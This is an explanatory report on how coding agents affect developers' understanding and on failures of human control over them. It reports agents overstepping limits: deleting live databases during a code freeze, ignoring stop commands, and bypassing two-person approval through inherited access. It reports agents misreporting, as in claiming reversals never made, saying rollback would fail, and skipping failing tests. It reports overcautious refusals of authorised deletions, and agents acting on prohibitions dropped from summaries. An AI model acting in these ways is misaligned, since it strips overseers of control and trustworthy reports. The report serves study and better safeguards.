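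Cognitive debt is older than AI. Storey expects a team to understand enough of its system collectively, but doesn't expect any one person to understand all of it. Some developers think even this much understanding is often unnecessary, and compare trusting agents to managers trusting their teams. But an agent can't reliably give the reason for a decision if nobody wrote it down.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. Some described teams that noticed the gap in their understanding only when they had to change or repair something. One writer contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who understood the system with a four-hour investigation by people who didn't. These accounts don't show how common the problem is, because people who worry about it are more likely to write about it. The number of sources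 also peaked in March 2026, a month after a blog post by Storey had spread the term "cognitive debt".

Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they programmed with AI, they had less control over design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But their answers about finding and fixing bugs were practically the same with and without AI. This is some evidence that these losses don't cause much practical harm, unless AI now does the part of bug fixing that needs understanding.

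### Agentic entropy

Agents can also move a system away from its design, which makes it harder to understand. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) calls this drift "agentic entropy". Each change works locally, but together the changes depart from the intended structure. Technical debt is what the drift leaves in the code, and cognitive debt is the loss of understanding among the people who supervise the agents. The paper argues that all three reinforce each other, since reviewers who know the system less well notice fewer departures from its design.

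In the paper's example, a web shop has a rule that all database access goes through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue. The agent stores products in memory and, to fetch them quickly, queries the database directly from another part of the code. The catalogue gets faster, the tests pass, and the query looks ordinary to the reviewer. Suppose the module also hides products withdrawn from sale. The new query would show them again, and only a reviewer who knew the rule would be likely to see why.

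The example is invented, and the paper doesn't measure how often such drift happens. Its remedy, recording the agent's reasoning and comparing it with written design rules, is also untested. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found little sign of general decay. Across the three eras it compared, the median density of "code smells", common signs of poor structure, fell from 0.453 to 0.378 in Java projects and from 0.298 to 0.197 in Python projects. But this general measure doesn't include each project's own rules, so it could miss the query in the web shop.

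### Students who built a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand their code less well when an agent writes it. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students had up to 50 minutes, and none knew they would be asked questions afterward.

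The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it. Some questions were about which functions existed in their files, and others were about what a piece of code did or how changing it would affect the page. Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this part.

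Agent users finished the first task faster than chatbot users and met more of its requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. A gap that size would typically put the average agent user below nearly four-fifths of the chatbot users. How well a student's game worked barely predicted how well the student understood it, so a teacher who saw only the finished games couldn't have told which students understood their code.

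On the additions, agent users did about as well as chatbot users, or slightly better. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent users started with better code but understood it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because a student who got a high score by hand was probably more capable than one who got the same score with an agent. A short quiz on web programming beforehand can correct for only part of that difference. Taken at face value, the results show that the agent users lost understanding but did not get worse at small additions made the same day.

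Students who reviewed the agent's changes more actively understood more. The seven who at least sometimes accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically by sending another request. However, the file-by-file group had also done better on the earlier quiz, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Some of the gap between agent and chatbot users may exist because agent users finished sooner and so spent less time with the code. They also had little reason to study a game that nobody would maintain. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Agent users recognised that they understood less, but still preferred the agent.

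### Learning a new programming library

Developers also need general skills that carry over from one system to another. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomised experiment for Anthropic on how AI affects learning such a skill. The 52 participants used Python regularly, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but were told to work as fast as they could.

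In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group using AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to solve them. Their explanation resembles Bainbridge's concern about plant operators who had never run the process by hand.

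Results differed greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
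| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who used the AI to understand the library scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The groups were tiny, and the people who asked questions may already have been more interested or more able. A larger experiment could test this by assigning people to each method. If the difference remained, asking questions about the AI's code would add about five minutes to a twenty-minute task and preserve most of the learning.

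Anthropic expects coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did. It sells such an agent, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the harm. But the quiz came right after the tasks, and people might make up the difference over months of work. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data can't show whether AI erodes skills across the population, because records of AI use don't show what people could do without it.

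### When someone else takes over the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found no clear harm to developers who inherit code written with AI. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant, and the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. In the second, new developers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without using AI. Neither their speed nor the quality of their code differed significantly between solutions written with AI and those written without it.

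This is good evidence that AI assistance didn't make the code much harder to work with, but the experiment couldn't detect cognitive debt. Developers in the second phase were extending code that other people had written, so they had no author's understanding of it to lose. AI could remove the advantage that authors normally have over strangers when they return to their own code, even if strangers find the code as readable as before. Testing this would require bringing back the original authors after some months and comparing them with newcomers. Borg and colleagues leave cognitive debt to future work. They also ran the experiment in late 2024, before most developers had coding agents.

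Other research on maintenance is mixed. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) contrasts this result with a study by Xu and colleagues, which linked AI adoption to more rework and more review effort. According to *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), researchers still know too little about how AI-written code affects maintenance in the long run.

The findings of the Borg and Balepur experiments are compatible, since code can stay readable while its authors know it less well. A company whose developers often inherit code from strangers would lose little from this. A company would lose more if it relies on authors to maintain their own code or to notice when an agent's change conflicts with an old decision.

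### Human review in public AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that auditors question AI researchers about their own work to find out whether the researchers understand it. They first looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI, and the true share is higher because many tools leave none. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

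Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without AI traces. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests. In June 2026, weighting by pull requests gave rates of 79% without traces and 71% with them, while weighting by core contributors gave 78% for both.

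For example, suppose a project with ten people and a project with two each merge 100 AI-written pull requests. If people review 80 in the larger project and 50 in the smaller one, the overall review rate is 65%. Weighting each project's rate by its number of contributors gives 75%, because the larger project counts five times as much. The lower rate for AI-written code therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of code for the size of their team.

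Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators", which suggests people running many agents, but they chose the accounts by volume alone and didn't check who or what wrote the code. The review rate for these accounts fell from about 50% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, while their share of merged pull requests rose from 5% to 15%. The fall was concentrated in projects that were not active in every quarter studied, where the June rate was about 13%, compared with 44% in projects that were.

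Reviewers' comments declined more widely. In early 2024, reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on pull requests without AI traces and 1.4 on those with them. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. However, the average reviewed pull request without AI traces had grown from about 370 lines to 600, so the number of comments on each fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1. Pull requests with AI traces also got about 1.1 comments each. Some of the added lines may not have needed reading, because the count includes files generated by software. Reviewers probably do give each line less attention, but the drop in comments per thousand lines exaggerates the decline.

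### How a comprehension audit would work

The proposed audit would test whether reviewers understood the code, which counting reviews and comments can't show. The test would be a meeting much like the oral defence of a thesis. Outside experts would work inside an AI company for months, with access to its code, documents and experiments. They would choose pieces of work to examine, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. Some would be chosen at random and others because of warning signs, for example when a team's output rises while its review comments fall.

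The auditors prepare without telling the people responsible for the work. The meeting has to take place soon after they announce the audit, so that nobody has time to catch up on work they never understood. The company decides who attends, but the auditors can call in others who did important parts of the work. They spend about 90 minutes asking what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. Team members also have to mention anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

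The auditors expect a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process behind it, and a good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since researchers often can't. As in Storey's account of shared understanding, no single person has to know everything, but at least one has to be able to answer each important question. A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail.

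In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team builds a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically forwards the best one. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the program excludes any test that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, the team finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests. It could have forwarded a version whose test never finished, and nobody knows whether it did. The team fails the audit, although reviewers had checked every pull request and all the automated tests had passed. In another example, an engineer excludes an odd result without good justification but can explain what happened and which causes were plausible. That team passes, with a recommendation to analyse errors more rigorously.

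After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or one in a critical system, the unit responsible loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the company has to treat the work as failed and hold it back. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues rule out discipline for individuals, partly to avoid creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

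### The cost of an audit, and what a trial could find out

Nobody has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of about 22 audits at one AI company over three months, in which the auditors would have no power to stop releases. They estimate 1,000 hours of work for the auditors and 150 for the company, or about 52 hours per audit. The estimate excludes the auditors' initial training and setting up their access.

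If a share *f* of a company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, provided auditors recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the chance drops to 68%.

As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, a pilot that found no failures would be hard to interpret. The staff might understand their work, or the audit might fail to detect what they don't understand. Researchers could tell by also questioning a few people about someone else's project that they had only briefly studied. If they passed too, the questions would be too easy. Researchers would also need to find out whether people who pass notice more faults in an agent's later changes, which neither Balepur and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin tested. Audits might help even if they detect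 little, since people who expect questions may check more carefully, as people who felt accountable for their decisions did in a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite.

Few small companies could spend 52 hours examining one piece of work. Some of the practitioners whose writing Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed suggest a less demanding rule, that at least one person must fully understand each AI-generated change before its release. One practitioner describes setting up an agent to quiz developers about new code and block them from saving it until they can explain it. At the company with the reset page, a colleague could ask whoever is about to approve the faster version why the old one waited half a second.

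## Thirty incidents in which a limit on an agent failed

An agent may change code that a developer has told it to leave alone. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit during a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

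The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin believed this at first, but he later recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

Replit's chief executive announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of live and development databases. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

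Effective control over an agent includes limiting what it can do before it starts, stopping it while it acts, and reversing what it has done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents with AI systems ranging from chatbots to coding agents, and finds that products gave people a way to hand over authority but almost no way to limit it.

### How Yan chose the incidents

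*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public pages where users report problems with coding agents: 14 with Claude Code, 12 with OpenAI's Codex and 4 with Google's Gemini CLI. Yan used a script to rank 1,161 reports by apparent relevance, then screened 106 reports to find the incidents. In each, a user had expected some limit or control to work, and the agent's action, or a change in its limits, had real consequences.

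These counts can't be read as rates, because Yan picked incidents that users had documented well, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. They also don't show that Gemini CLI is safer than Claude Code. Yan left 510 promising reports unread and was still finding new kinds of technical fault when he or she stopped reading. Yan also classified every incident alone, with an AI assistant suggesting categories, and planned a second pass to check for consistency but never did it.

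A larger study suggests that such failures are not isolated. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 incidents among 16,586 public reports about AI coding tools and rated 326 of them as high or critical severity. Several people classified the incidents and agreed closely in trial rounds. Most often, agents broke explicit restrictions, destroyed data or code, or got around access controls. The figures cover only what users chose to report.

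### The limit people think they have set

Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the limit a person relies on when letting an agent continue without asking again. It often combines things of very different strength. A developer working on the reset page might use the settings to block the agent from the customer database, ask it in writing to keep the half-second wait, and expect it to ask before deleting files because it always has. All three may feel like limits, but the software enforces only the block. The AI model may or may not follow the written request, and its habit of asking before deleting files doesn't guarantee that it will ask next time.

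In 12 of the 30 incidents, people relied on the behaviour described in the product's documentation or on its screens. In five they relied on a setting, in five on a written instruction, and in one on the agent's past behaviour. In the other seven they gave no particular basis. Hardly anyone said which of these the software would enforce. Yan sorted the incidents by the gap between the limit people relied on and the one they actually had.

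| Gap | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken control: the person understood the limit correctly, but it didn't hold | 3 | A schedule capped at 17 runs started 116, by the user's own count |
| Unclear enforcement: the limit existed, but the person couldn't see what it covered | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions for three days |
| A written instruction taken for an enforced rule | 5 | An agent deleted thousands of current notes from a user who had asked to see a list first |
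| Unknown capability: the person didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved changes |

The user who lost the notes had written the request without punctuation, and another person pointed out that it could be misread. An enforced rule requiring confirmation before any deletion would have protected the notes however the agent read the request.

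### Rules that never loaded and rules that never applied

One Claude Code user kept safety rules in certain project folders and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there, as the documentation described. But Claude Code loaded the rules only when the agent opened a file with one particular reading tool. In auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most permission prompts, the agent had instructions to prefer typed commands for reading and changing files, so it edited files in those folders without loading the rules.

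One of the agent's commands put an invisible stray character into a text file. The damage spread to the project's history, its shared copy and the backups. The user noticed days later, when Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, stopped treating the file as text. Restoring the backup brought the damage back. A controlled demonstration confirmed that the rules loaded only when the agent used the reading tool. Loading them might not have prevented the damage, because they were text instructions that the AI model could have failed to follow.

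A Gemini CLI user wanted to prevent the agent from ever deleting a branch, a separate line of work on the code. The product's documentation page *Policy engine* explains how to write a rule that denies a command, so that it will be "blocked automatically". The user wrote rules against deleting branches and running other dangerous commands, then checked the tool's list, which showed 14 active rules. The agent still deleted a branch, twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the problem and found that the software had loaded the rules but didn't apply them to typed commands. The user recovered the branch from a copy on a server, but would have lost any work that existed only on that computer.

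This user seems to have taken every reasonable precaution except testing the rule. Asking the agent to delete an empty test branch would have revealed the fault without losing any work.

Yan classifies the Gemini incident as a broken control and the Claude Code incident as unclear enforcement, because Claude Code's rule loader worked as designed. Yan counts 17 cases of unclear enforcement and 3 broken controls, and concludes that more reliable controls would not fix most of these failures and that people mainly need to see what each control covers. But a user whose documented rules don't load could reasonably call that a broken control. Yan also classifies a Codex fault as unclear enforcement, although Codex's developers fixed it as an ordinary bug. Another researcher might have found more than three broken controls, so the split is weak evidence for prioritizing clearer displays over more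 reliable software.

A limit that works for people can also fail for an agent that uses their access. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the system it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. The rule was based on the assumption that anyone with this access would be a person using their own judgement.

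### Why people noticed late

None of the people in Yan's incidents noticed a problem before the action began. Nine noticed while it was under way, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after it had done damage. The absence of early detections is partly a result of how Yan chose the incidents, since a user who prevents a problem has no consequences to report. The 16 late detections are more informative, because Yan could equally have included incidents that people caught during the action.

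*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the analysis of 290 public reports, found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that included this information. This is compatible with Yan's figures, because a user can notice immediately that a folder is gone and still be too late to save it. The paper also found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described its reaction.

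*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of failures, including ones in which users lost only time or money. The researchers used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent hadn't done a task the way its user expected. The model found 6,623 examples, though it missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people also checked. The researchers sorted the examples into 23 categories in seven groups.

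| Group | Share of examples | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports work that it hasn't done |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
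| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It makes failing tests "pass" by skipping them |

They then showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of these failures. Users generally expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. For example, they considered getting around a security control very serious and hard to notice, while they found excessive flattery annoying but easy to see.

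These ratings measure what people expect. Users who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. They may have learned to recognise it. But someone whose agent had secretly bypassed a security control would probably have said they had never experienced that, so the users who reported a failure were mostly those who had noticed it.

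### Stopping an agent

People fully contained the problem in six of Yan's 30 incidents, partly contained it in eight, and tried but failed in another eight. In five they didn't try, and in the other three the outcome is unknown.

Sometimes an agent does damage before anyone can react. Wang and colleagues report that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, working on a routine task for the company PocketOS, deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access key that the company had for managing web addresses, which also allowed deleting live data. A key limited to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion, while a stop button would have been of little use.

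A stop request may also have no effect. Another agent began deleting a woman's emails and ignored the repeated commands to stop that she sent by phone. She had to shut the program down from her computer, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues note that people who regained control usually did so outside the conversation in which they directed the agent.

Telling an agent to stop can make things worse even when it obeys. A Gemini CLI user in Yan's study typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but treated the message as a reason to clean up, and tried to undo its changes with a command that discards all recent edits to a file. It did not check whether the user had unsaved work there.

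In a Codex incident, one part of the software reported an error even though another part had already made the change. The user tried again and created duplicate work. Similarly, someone who stops a payment halfway needs to know whether the money has left the account before deciding what to do next.

### Recovery and the question of which state is real

Recovery took moderate effort in 11 of the 30 incidents, high or extreme effort in seven, and little effort in one. The other 11 reports did not mention recovery. Outcomes were somewhat better in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Among the reports that indicated whether users could recover, 31% described an easy recovery and 29% a laborious one. In the other 40%, users permanently lost something or the agent irreversibly leaked a secret.

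An agent may also destroy what people need for recovery. Wang and colleagues report that when a user of Google's Antigravity asked its agent to clear one project's temporary files, the agent deleted everything on that section of the disk. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

An agent's report can also mislead people. Al Hasan and Biswas found that in 86 of their 547 incidents, an agent claimed to have done or checked something without evidence that it had. In one, a developer told Claude to add code without changing any existing code. Claude changed a settings file anyway, and the system wouldn't start. It then said it had reversed the change, but the change was still there. A developer who believed that report would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. Comparing the file with an earlier copy is safer than asking the agent.

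Some of the people Yan studied couldn't tell which version of their work was current. One Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown and finished the work. After two more restarts, the newer conversation was gone, and an old saved point appeared with a button marked "Continue". The user didn't press it, because the agent might have repeated steps that had already had real effects. If it had sent reset emails to customers, for example, it could have sent them again.

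In related incidents, Codex showed an old point in the conversation although the later work was still on disk. Users traced this to a usage figure stored as a decimal, which the software couldn't read, so the display stopped updating. Yan then confirmed the cause in the code. Codex's developers merged a fix in September 2026, but it prevented only new cases, and users whose history was already stuck had to edit the saved files by hand. Anyone who trusted the display might have redone the later work or overwritten it with the older version.

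### When the software refuses an authorised action

In three incidents, the limits were too strict. One Codex user had given the agent full access and set it never to ask for approval. It still refused to delete temporary folders that the user had checked and agreed to delete, giving only the reason "blocked by policy". The user couldn't approve the deletion because the settings ruled out approval requests. Another user found that a hidden setting, saved separately, was overriding the visible one.

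These refusals destroyed nothing, but like many of the harmful incidents, they happened because the person couldn't see which setting decided the outcome. A user who often meets unexplained refusals may also be tempted to switch off protections, including useful ones, until the agent works.

### Three requirements for better controls

Yan proposes three design requirements, and presents them as ideas to test.

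The first is to show where a permission applies. When people hand over a task, the product should tell them which part of the software enforces a limit, which actions the limit covers, how long it lasts, and what can switch it off. The user with rules in project folders would have learned that those rules didn't cover typed commands. This wouldn't have helped the Gemini CLI user, whose screen already listed the rules as active. For such cases, Yan wants a visible record that the software checked the rule when the agent acted.

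After a stop, products should also show people which actions the agent completed and which it cancelled, and trying again must not repeat a completed action. If the software refuses an action, it should give the reason and let the person approve only that action.

A recovery screen should show which state it restores and what "Continue" will repeat. It should also distinguish between restoring the conversation, the files and any outside system.

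All three requirements give people more to read, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that was displayed on their screen. Better displays will probably help most after something has gone wrong, when people are looking for an explanation. Before that, making mistakes reversible may help more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the harm in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This protects files on the user's computer, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

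The people in Yan's study who described changing how they worked mostly moved towards controls they could inspect, such as a program that checks each change before the agent makes it. But Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a failure most often changed the instructions they gave the agent, which accounted for 36% of the remedies they described. That is quick and may often work, but it leaves them relying on limits that software doesn't enforce.

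### A test that removed the prohibitions

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models in a simulated workplace to see how changing one condition would affect what an agent did, which incident reports can't show. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as sorting email or moving data, that it could complete without breaking any rules. The researchers independently varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether it could still see what it must not do, and whether a forbidden action was available.

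The second condition imitates a long session. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so as a session grows, the software around the model replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. In half the runs, the researchers used a summary that kept the goal and the progress but left out the prohibitions. The three conditions had two settings each, which gave eight combinations. The researchers ran each combination five times with each of five models on each of six tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs.

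Ying and colleagues count any forbidden action that takes effect as loss of control, even if people could easily reverse it. This is a much lower threshold than losing effective control. The table shows the share of runs with such an action, and each figure is based on 300 runs.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the prohibitions | 0% | 9.3% |
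| Summary left the prohibitions out | 0% | 55% |

When the forbidden action was available, missing prohibitions raised the share of runs in which the agent took it from 9.3% to 55%. This comparison is more informative than the rise from 0% to 55%, because an agent can't take an action that isn't available. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the share from 49% to 61% in runs with both missing prohibitions and an available action.

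In one task, the operator asked for a plan to return a live service to its previous version, and told the agent not to carry it out. If a trial check failed, the agent had to report this and wait for the person in charge of releases. The check failed. An agent whose summary included only the goal, the failed check and the available rollback changed the live service. When the summary also included the prohibition, the same model asked for permission.

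The researchers then gave agents ten new tasks that put them under pressure and made forbidden actions available. Agents took a forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs when the summary of the conversation left out the prohibitions, and in none of 250 runs when they could see the original instructions. Without the prohibitions, the rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. On four of the tasks, agents also behaved safely in all 100 runs with a summary that kept the prohibitions, so shortening the conversation was not itself the problem.

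This is strong evidence that missing prohibitions caused the forbidden actions in these tasks, since the researchers changed nothing else. It can't show how often real products lose a prohibition, because the researchers wrote the faulty summaries on purpose. The incident reports are some evidence that agents lose track of restrictions in practice. Al Hasan and Biswas found 89 incidents in which an agent lost track of the project's state and overrode restrictions from earlier in the session, though faulty summaries may not have caused all of them.

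A user may not realise that the agent has lost sight of a prohibition, which the user can often still read by scrolling up. In Ying and colleagues' test, the agent's messages stayed confident and gave no sign that a prohibition was missing. Repeating important prohibitions before a risky step would help, but in the first experiment, agents that could see them still took forbidden actions in 9.3% of the runs where one was available. For the reset page, giving the agent a test database with invented customers is safer than telling it not to touch the real one.

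## When agents also do the checking: a healthcare platform built by a non-programmer

People can keep an agent away from real customer data without being able to read the code it writes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman who depended on measures like this because she had no formal training in software engineering. Using coding agents, she built and ran a platform for a healthcare practice, though she couldn't have written the software herself. The platform supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handled access rights, backups and audits in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the woman, whom they call "the operator", in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records where they could.

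### What she delegated and what she kept

One agent wrote the code. At the start of each session it reread the project's rulebook and its lists of tasks and known problems, because it remembered nothing from earlier sessions. The operator described the feature she wanted, and approved or changed the agent's proposed approach before it wrote any code. The new code then had to pass the project's tests. A second agent, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation with the operator, reviewed the code. The change then went to a staging site, a private copy of the platform where she could try it, and reached the live platform only if she approved it.

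She also occasionally started new agents to search more of the system for problems that the routine reviews had missed. For difficult decisions, she asked AI models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers, and weighed their recommendations herself.

Agents could suggest lessons to carry into later sessions, but a lesson became a lasting rule only if she approved it. She also decided what entered the live platform. Approving rules mattered as much, because a bad rule could have affected every later session. File permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from real data, so this limit didn't depend on the agents following an instruction.

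Ferris and Bonilla conclude that her control lay mainly at these points. But the right to approve gives a person real control only if she can tell when to refuse. The operator could see on the staging site whether a page worked as she intended, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. For those she relied on reports from other software, and that is where the clearest failures occurred.

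### Four failures in the checks

This software included monitors, which are programs that watch a running system or an agent and report or block problems. Several monitors checked that certain backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. For example, a monitor that looks for the message "backup finished" will report success even if the process has saved an empty file. A better check would restore the latest backup on a spare computer and look up a known appointment. Until someone discovered the fault, the operator lacked effective control over recovery, because there might have been no usable backup if she had ordered a restore.

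An audit also stopped running without producing any failure. If an audit sends a message only when it finds a problem, a month without messages can mean either that everything is fine or that the audit is no longer running. One remedy is to have every run leave a dated record and raise an alarm when a record is overdue.

The pass rate in another report included only the checks that had produced a result. The table uses invented numbers for a system with 50 checks to show how this can mislead.

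| | Passed | Failed | No result | Reported pass rate | Share of all 50 known to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks run | 46 | 4 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| Ten checks stop, including the four that failed | 40 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The reported rate rises from 92% to 100%, although nobody has fixed anything and a fifth of the checks have stopped. This is likely to happen in practice because a fault that makes a check fail can also make it crash. Dividing by the number of checks that should have run would give 80%, and the drop would prompt someone to investigate.

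The most serious failure came from a monitor that could attempt repairs. It classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. For example, if a payroll calculation normally took an hour and a monitor restarted anything that ran for more than 20 minutes, the calculation would never finish, and the monitor would treat each new attempt as another failure. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that a check should not have enough authority for one wrong result to cause immediate harm. The monitor could, for instance, have been allowed one restart before needing the operator's approval.

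### Testing the tests

The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She checked whether a test worked by having the failure it was supposed to detect recreated on purpose. If the test still passed, it did not detect that failure. For example, to check the test for expired links on the password-reset page, a developer could remove the links' time limit and run the test, which should then fail.

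This method doesn't require reading the test, so it suits someone who can't program. It would have exposed most of the faulty monitors. Someone could have damaged a copy of a backup, switched off the audit, or started a long but legitimate task, and watched how the monitor responded. But the method covers only the failures that somebody thinks of recreating. An operator who can't write code presumably also needs an agent to plant the fault, and then has to check that the agent did so.

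To see what her checks left out, Ferris and Bonilla compared them with three public lists of common security weaknesses and the security rules for American health data. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), which suggests that learning from failures had led to fairly broad coverage. This doesn't show that the checks worked for all 69 items, and an attacker might need only one of the 15 gaps.

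The case shows that a non-programmer can run such a platform and find serious faults in its supervision, but it can't show how many faults remain. Ferris and Bonilla didn't assess whether the platform was secure or lawful, and they had no similar project without these checks for comparison. They also warn that the operator's part in creating the system may have made the account too favourable. Outside engineers could run a stronger test by planting faults throughout a copy of the platform and counting how many her agents and monitors detect.

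### Why people stopped reading machine code

Programmers have given up reading code once before. Until the 1950s they wrote much of their software as machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. FORTRAN, introduced in 1957, let them write something closer to ordinary formulas, which a program called a compiler translated into machine code. Checking every translated instruction became less and less practical. Ferris and Bonilla point out that other forms of assurance took over:

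- mathematical proofs that a translation method is correct (1967)
- standard sets of test programs (1973)
- automatic checks of each individual translation (1998)
- a realistic compiler with a proof of correctness (2009)
- random programs run through several compilers to see whether the results differ (2011)

Programmers didn't wait for all of these. The compiler with a proof came half a century after FORTRAN, so for decades people must have relied largely on tests and on their experience that compilers worked. This supports the view that unread code can be safe enough to use, but not that people can stop reading code as soon as a tool becomes convenient.

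Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison is weaker for agents. A programming language has defined rules, so people can say exactly when a compiler has made a mistake. A request such as "Add a page where customers can reset a forgotten password" leaves an agent to guess much of what the person wants, and no proof can establish that it guessed correctly. Unlike a compiler, an agent also acts on systems that change as it works, and it may delete a customer database or alter the tests meant to check its work.

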